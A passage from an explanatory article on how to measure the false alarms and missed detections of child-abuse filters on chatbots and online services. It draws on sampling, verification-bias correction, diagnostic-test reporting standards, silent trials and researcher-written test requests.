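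Far fewer cases go on to local investigators. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said the office had forwarded about 16,000 cases to state authorities from the 2024 reports, according to heise's *Sexual abuse*. He also said that 75% of leads identify a suspect, and that he expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to keep connection records for three months. Three-quarters of the criminally relevant reports would be about 80,000, which is consistent with 16,000 cases if each case combined about five reports. Otherwise, many relevant reports went no further for some other reason. Either way, dividing 16,000 by 205,728 does not give the filters' precision.

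### Flags that help to find children

Reports from filters also start investigations that might otherwise never happen. The BDK, a German detectives' association, says that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse images begin with reports from companies' automatic detection. Its view carries some weight because, although it supports the EU's voluntary scheme, it clearly rejects mandatory scanning of private messages. Bundestag (2025), a German parliamentary paper, says that police rely on such reports for a considerable part of the crimes they solve. It gives a figure of 89,336 criminally relevant reports for 2023, so the 2024 figure was 19% higher.

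An investigation doesn't always lead to a child in danger. Many cases concern people who shared old pictures, and the police may already know the victims or have no way to identify them. Austria's figures link reports to children most directly. Police there identified six children from 18,276 reports in 2024, or one for about every 3,000. If half of the Austrian reports were irrelevant under local law, as in Germany, the police read about 1,500 irrelevant reports for each child they identified. Many people would accept that number to stop the abuse of a child, especially if the police dismissed most of those reports without contacting anyone.

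Totals of possible victims are less reliable. NCMEC said that in 2021 it had alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 "potential new child victims", and The New York Times found that Mark's and Cassio's sons were among them. Two errors barely change a total that large, but nobody has published how many of the other children had been abused. A count of children the police have identified and protected would be better evidence of what filters achieve.

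Some safeguards for parents would make it harder to rescue children. If Google had asked Mark to explain his photographs before it reported him, it might have avoided the police inquiry, but asking a real abuser the same question would warn them to destroy evidence. The police searched Mark's account within a week, and if his son had been in danger, that speed could have protected the boy. Once the police had investigated and found no crime, Google no longer had this reason to keep the account closed, because giving Mark back his email and family photographs would not have made it harder to catch an abuser.

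## How to measure a filter under the conditions of its use

An evaluation of Google's filter could easily have counted the flag on Mark's photographs as correct, because Google's reviewer had upheld it. To find out how often a filter is wrong, a service needs a better way to decide what each item was, and it must check the items the filter passed as well as those it flagged. Medical researchers have worked on both problems for decades, and most of their methods also suit filters.

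### What to decide before testing

The service should first write down which traffic it is testing, for example all typed requests from adult accounts in one week, and whether it is counting requests, conversations or accounts. The same flags can have a precision of 83% by message and 9% by account. The service should test the threshold already in use, because a developer who chooses one after seeing the results will tend to pick one that happened to do well on that sample.

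The test should also measure what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a ban, the test should count banned accounts. If it leads to a refusal, the test should send each request through every layer of the service and count how many people get a useful answer.

A written definition of abuse has to cover difficult cases in advance. A thirteen-year-old who tells a chatbot that her stepfather is abusing her is not making an abusive request, so flagging her message is a false alarm, and the most harmful kind. Disclosures like hers should have their own label, because these false alarms would be hidden if they were counted together with flagged questions about nappy rash. Reviewers also need a label for requests they can't classify, because a teacher and an offender might ask the same question about how groomers win a child's trust.

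The service then needs two samples. A random sample of all traffic shows how the filter performs overall, but in the invented traffic only about 300 of every 3,000 requests would be family requests. A separate sample of family requests shows how the filter treats the people it is most likely to flag. If software selects these requests by topic, reviewers should also check some of the requests it didn't select, or the sample will leave out parents who word their questions unusually.

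### Who decides what a request was

Reviewers shouldn't see the filter's score, because someone who knows that a request was flagged may look harder for signs of abuse. But they should see more context than the filter did. Google's reviewer had only Mark's pictures, and the fact that cleared him was in his messages. The rest of a conversation may similarly explain a typed question.

Two people should label each request independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The service should publish how often they disagreed and calculate its results twice, counting the disputed requests once as abusive and once as harmless. If the two results differ widely, a larger sample won't help much, and the definition of an abusive request needs work.

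Language models can make labelling cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a picture-sharing service, estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A language model, first tested against the majority verdict of three people, labels a sample every day. This method is about 15 times faster than human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much. The system covers pictures and posts, not chats.

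A model that labels requests is also a kind of filter, and it raises false alarms too. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms. If only 1 request in 10,000 were abusive, about ten in eleven flags would be false alarms at the same error rate. Specialists would therefore have to check every request the model labeled abusive, along with a random sample of those it labeled harmless.

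All of these methods require a person or software to read private conversations. A service could ask users for permission, which should work well for the family sample, since many parents would probably donate a question about a rash. Asking would work badly for measuring missed abuse, because offenders are unlikely to volunteer, so the service would have to use its own staff, remove names and delete the sample afterwards.

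Pinterest never uses its measurement labels to act against anyone. A child-safety service couldn't promise the same, because a reviewer might find a child in danger, and American companies must report CSAM once they know about it. Users should hear this before they agree to take part.

### What zero false alarms can prove

If a filter flags none of 3,000 harmless requests, its false-alarm rate may still be above zero. With a false-alarm rate of F and independent errors, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless requests is (1 − F)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when F is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

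Medical researchers use the rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no side effects doesn't prove a treatment is safe, and recommends asking how carefully the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. A limit of 0.1% may be too high, because at that rate the invented filter's precision was only 8.3% when 1 request in 10,000 was abusive. The table shows how many harmless requests a filter would have to pass without a false alarm to guarantee higher precision, assuming it catches 90% of abuse.

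| Precision wanted, if 1 request in 10,000 is abusive | Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Harmless requests needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 11,000 | about 33,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1.1 million | about 3.3 million |

The invented developer's original test was much too small for this purpose. It found one false alarm in 1,000 harmless requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate of about 0.003% to 0.56%. Even if ordinary traffic had contained the same kinds of request as the test, precision at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 could have been anywhere from 1.6% to 78%.

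The rule of three also applies only if each request is a separate piece of evidence. If the 3,000 requests came from 150 parents who each asked 20 similar questions, they might provide little more evidence than 150 separate requests, and the limit would then be 2%. Taking one request per account avoids the problem.

When abuse is rare, almost all requests are harmless, so the overall false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the share of all requests that the filter flags. The invented filter flags 0.599% of its traffic and has a false-alarm rate of 0.590%. Every service can count its flags without labelling any requests, so a company could publish this upper limit immediately.

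The rate for family requests does require labels, but not very many. Checking 3,000 of them at a minute each would take 50 hours.

### Sampling by score

Missed abuse is much harder to measure. If 1 request in 10,000 is abusive, reviewers have to label about a million random requests to find 100 abusive ones. At a minute each, that is nearly 17,000 hours of work, almost all of it spent on ordinary requests.

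Reviewers can find more abuse with fewer labels if they sample heavily from requests with high scores and lightly from the rest. They then weight each labelled request by one divided by its chance of selection. If they label a random third of a score band, for example, each labelled request counts as three. This weighting corrects for the uneven sampling as long as every request had some chance of selection, including those the filter didn't flag.

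In this invented example, the service divides its million requests into three bands by score and has reviewers label 10,000 of them. The traffic contains 100 abusive requests, and the filter has flagged 90 of those, but the service doesn't know either number.

| Invented score band | Requests | Labelled | Found abusive | Weight | Estimated abusive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,985 | 1,995 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
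| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Low scores | 974,015 | 3,005 | 0 | 324 | 0 |

The estimated precision is 30/1,995, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 2%. A random sample of 10,000 would have included about 60 flagged requests and one abusive request, so sampling by score works much better.

The estimated detection rate is 90/98, or 92%, which is close to the true 90% but very uncertain. Reviewers found no abuse among 3,005 low-scoring requests, but by the rule of three, the rate of abuse in that band could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or some 970 abusive requests. The filter's detection rate could therefore be as low as 8%. A single abusive request in that sample would have counted as 324 and lowered the estimate to 21%.

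To show that the low band contained no more than 10 abusive requests, reviewers would have to label about 292,000 of them and find none. This would take one person nearly three years, which only a large company could afford. Reviewers' mistakes could also inflate the estimate of missed abuse. If they wrongly called 1 in 1,000 harmless requests abusive, the original 3,005 labels would include about three such errors, which would add almost 1,000 missed cases to the estimate when scaled up to the whole band. Several people should therefore check any apparent abuse in the low band.

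Research on other subjects confirms that uneven sampling can save a lot of work. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Most paragraphs are about something else, so the researchers sampled 60 from each of ten bands of classifier scores and weighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the estimated detection rate was 0.014, versus 0.034 with random sampling. The spread of the estimated precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

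*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines sampling by band with a preference for items that the classifier is likely to get wrong. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the method's estimates of the error rate had about a ninth of the squared error of estimates from random sampling. The benefit was much smaller on other data, and on one of the six datasets a simpler method without bands did clearly better.

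At Pinterest, an item's chance of being selected for labeling depends on its views and its risk score. A small constant keeps that chance above zero, and new items without a score get the day's median score. With the same number of labels, this method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, however, favoring high scores very strongly made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as favoring them moderately. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any are as low as 1 in 10,000.

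These methods work best when the score predicts the true label well, a point *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) makes about one of them. But offenders try to mislead the filter, and one who learns to pose as a worried parent moves from the high band to the low one, where reviewers check few requests. A service can reduce this risk by forming the bands with a second model that reads whole conversations and doesn't share the filter's weaknesses. It should also repeat the measurement, because both offenders and ordinary users change what they write.

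### When reviewers check mostly flagged items

Many services already have labels from their daily review work, but mostly for flagged items. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how misleading such data can be. In their hypothetical example, 500 people are scanned for cancer, and doctors then take tissue samples from most of those with abnormal scans but only a tenth of the others.

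| Scan result | People | Checked | Found to have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people doctors checked, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, or 58%. Both figures are wrong for the whole group scanned, because doctors did not check most people with normal scans.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that applies the rates found among the checked members of each group to the whole group. If 50 of 75 checked people with abnormal scans had cancer, then about 67 of all 100 did. If 5 of 40 checked people with normal scans had it, then about 50 of all 400 did. The scan detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and cleared 350 of 383 healthy people, or 91%. It missed many cancers and raised few false alarms, although it had looked sensitive and prone to false alarms before the correction.

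For a filter, let n₁ be the number of flagged items and p₁ the share of checked flagged items that are abusive, and let n₀ and p₀ be the same figures for unflagged items. The corrected detection rate is

S = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀).

This is the same calculation as weighting by score band, but with only two bands, and it has the same weakness when reviewers find few missed cases. In the cancer example, finding two missed cancers instead of five would raise the corrected detection rate from 57% to 77%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases, when finding just one would have lowered the rate to 70%.

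The correction also assumes that reviewers chose the items to check at random within each group. A service that looks at unflagged messages only after a complaint will find far more abuse among them than a random check would, and will underestimate how well its filter works. Newer methods, such as those in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), aim for steadier estimates but still require checks on both groups. If nobody checks any unflagged items, no formula can supply p₀.

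Services with several layers can form a group for each combination of results, such as requests that the classifier passed but the chatbot refused. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three medical tests in this way.

Having specialists label the flagged items and a cheap model label the rest can also make the filter look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both kinds of error look rarer than they are. The cheap model could miss the same disguised requests as the filter, and the service would count them as harmless.

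### Estimating how common abuse is

Precision on another service depends on how common abuse is there. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978, works this out from the share of items that a test flags. If r is that share, then

prevalence = (r − F) / (S − F).

The formula subtracts the false alarms and scales up the rest to allow for missed cases. The developer in the earlier calculation used the same method when subtracting 1,000 false alarms from 1,090 flags.

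*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the rapid test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a prevalence anywhere from zero to almost 10%.

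Most of the uncertainty comes from those 32 people. If the test had wrongly flagged none of them, the estimate would have been 5.7%, but with two wrongly flagged it would have been −1.0%, which is an impossible value. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say that the estimator often gives negative results and treats the test's error rates as known when they are also estimates.

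The problem is far worse when abuse is rare. The invented filter flags 5,985 requests per million, and only 90 of those flags are correct. To tell 100 abusive requests per million from none, a service would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.009 percentage points. That would take about 2.8 million labelled harmless requests, more than the number it would have to read at random to find 100 abusive ones. The estimator can be useful where abuse is fairly common, as on Grok in early 2026, but a typical chatbot service would do better to sample requests by score.

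### Reporting the results

A service already using the filter can measure the precision of its flags directly, but a company considering buying it needs to estimate the precision on its own traffic. The developer should therefore report precision over a range of plausible prevalences. The table does this for the invented filter, with and without a reviewer who upholds 95% of true alarms and 2% of false ones.

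| Prevalence (invented filter) | Precision before review | Precision after review | False alarms per 10,000 family requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 88% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 42% | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15% | 7% | 500 |

The last column gives the figure that parents need, and a service can report it without knowing how common abuse is. The precision figures are based on a single mixture of harmless requests, so a parenting app would have to recalculate them for its own mixture.

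Each figure needs a confidence interval. If the filter flags 500 of 10,000 family requests, the 95% interval is about 460 to 540. The intervals are much wider for small groups. If the sample contains 200 questions in Turkish and the filter flags 10, the false-alarm rate for Turkish could be anywhere from 2.7% to 9.0%. A developer who wants to know whether Turkish-speaking parents get more false alarms should collect more of their questions. If the developer compares 20 such groups, one will probably look unusual by chance, so they should check any surprising result on a second sample.

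Medicine has standard checklists for reporting how accurate a diagnostic test is. The current version of STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, dates from 2015. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for AI with 18 new or modified items, developed with more than 240 contributors. Most of the items have an obvious counterpart for filters.

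| What a medical study should report | What a filter's developer should report |
|---|---|
| Whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | Whether requests came from a random draw or a ready-made collection |
| The cut-off for a positive result, and whether researchers fixed it in advance | The threshold, and when the developer chose it |
| Whether the people judging the true diagnosis knew the test result | Whether reviewers saw the score |
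| How researchers handled unclear results | What happened to requests that reviewers disagreed about |
| Which other conditions the healthy group had | How many of the harmless requests were family requests |
| Whether the data match the intended patients | Whether prevalence and the mixture of requests match real traffic |
| A table of test results against true diagnoses | All four cells of the outcome table |
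| Analysis of errors and bias | Error rates by language, the child's age and the kind of user |

The item about other conditions would help families most, because it would require a developer who had tested a filter only on requests about recipes and spreadsheets to disclose that.

A checklist doesn't ensure that researchers do the work it covers. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the rows for sample size and the assessment of bias are blank. But a reader can at least see these gaps, while omissions are harder to spot in a press release that mentions only 99% precision.

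STARD covers what researchers report. QUADAS-2, another medical tool, helps readers judge whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results. It covers how researchers selected patients, ran the test and established the true diagnosis, and whether every patient received the same checks. The invented developer's balanced test would do badly on selection. The results from fal and invideo AI describe only flagged items, so they would do badly on the last point if anyone used them to estimate missed abuse.

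### Closed test servers

Image filters are harder to test because a developer usually can't hold the abusive pictures that a test requires. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the new law lets ministers permit organisations to possess AI models built to create CSAM, for purposes such as testing what those models can do. An earlier government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers. These powers are aimed at image generators, so they may not help a company that wants to hold pictures for testing a filter.

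American developers have less legal protection. Arkansas exempts some testing from its state law, but this doesn't protect developers from stricter federal law, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told the publication that Congress should pass a narrow exemption so companies can test their models without fear of prosecution.

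François and colleagues propose closed servers that would avoid the problem. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a collection of verified material, developers would submit their classifiers, and the server would return results by content type and demographic group without giving anyone access to the pictures. Hospitals and universities use similar arrangements for confidential medical data. Buyers could compare detection rates because every vendor would face the same test.

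Such a server's collection would contain only abuse that somebody had found, and it could measure false alarms only if the host added harmless pictures, including bath-time photos and pictures that parents had taken for doctors. Families could donate these, though many would understandably refuse.

Developers could also learn to pass the test without making better filters. If a vendor submitted 20 equally good versions of a classifier that catches 80% of abuse, and the test contained 100 pictures, the best version would probably score about 87% by luck. The host should limit the number of attempts, publish all the results and replace some of the pictures regularly.

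A host's detection rate and a service's own false-alarm rate complement each other, because the host has abusive material that the service can't legally collect but lacks the service's everyday traffic.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a new filter scores live traffic but takes no action, so the service can see what it would have flagged before it blocks any parents. The existing filter should keep running during the trial so that children don't lose protection, and a person should review the new filter's most serious flags.

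Silent trials are especially useful for comparing two filters, because reviewers only need to label the requests on which the filters disagree. Suppose a new filter runs silently beside the invented filter on the same million requests and flags 3,000 of them, including 2,500 that the invented filter also flags.

| Invented silent trial | Requests | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the old filter | 3,485 | 5 | 3,480 |
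| Flagged only by the new filter | 500 | 10 | 490 |

The new filter catches five more abusive requests and raises 2,990 fewer false alarms. Reviewers established this with 3,985 labels. They didn't need to know how many abusive requests both filters missed, because those requests don't affect the comparison. But the trial doesn't show whether either filter is good enough to use.

A silent trial doesn't show how people will react once the new filter starts blocking requests. Some parents will rephrase their questions or give up, and some offenders will look for wording that gets through, so the service should keep measuring after the launch. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, recommends that companies repeat their simulated attacks when a model changes and base new ones on misuse they have seen. These attacks can expose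 weaknesses, but they don't measure the share of real abuse that a filter misses, because the testers choose which attacks to try.

### Written family requests

Outside researchers can't run a silent trial, because they have no access to a company's traffic. They can instead write family requests, or have a language model write them, and send them to the service. Nobody's privacy is at stake, and the researchers know that every request is harmless. They should still ask the company's permission, since sending many questions about children's bodies from one account might get the account banned.

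Requests written by researchers are good for finding out why a filter flags a message, because they can be written in pairs that differ in one detail, which are rare in real traffic. A researcher could send the father's question about his daughter's rash once with "vulva" and once with "private parts", or with and without a mention of the doctor. If the filter flags only one version of each pair, the difference in wording is probably the cause.

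Questions written by a language model are less reliable for estimating how many parents a filter stops. Real parents misspell words, leave out the child's age or attach a photograph without explanation. A model asked to imitate them may write much more clearly. The model-written questions in Ersoz and colleagues' test of ChatGPT's parental controls may have had this weakness.

A small sample of real questions would show how much this matters. A hospital that runs an advice line for parents could ask callers for permission to use their questions, remove identifying details and send 3,000 of the questions through the same service. If the filter flagged 1% of the requests researchers had written but 5% of the real ones, the researchers would know that their imitations were too easy and could make them more like the real questions.
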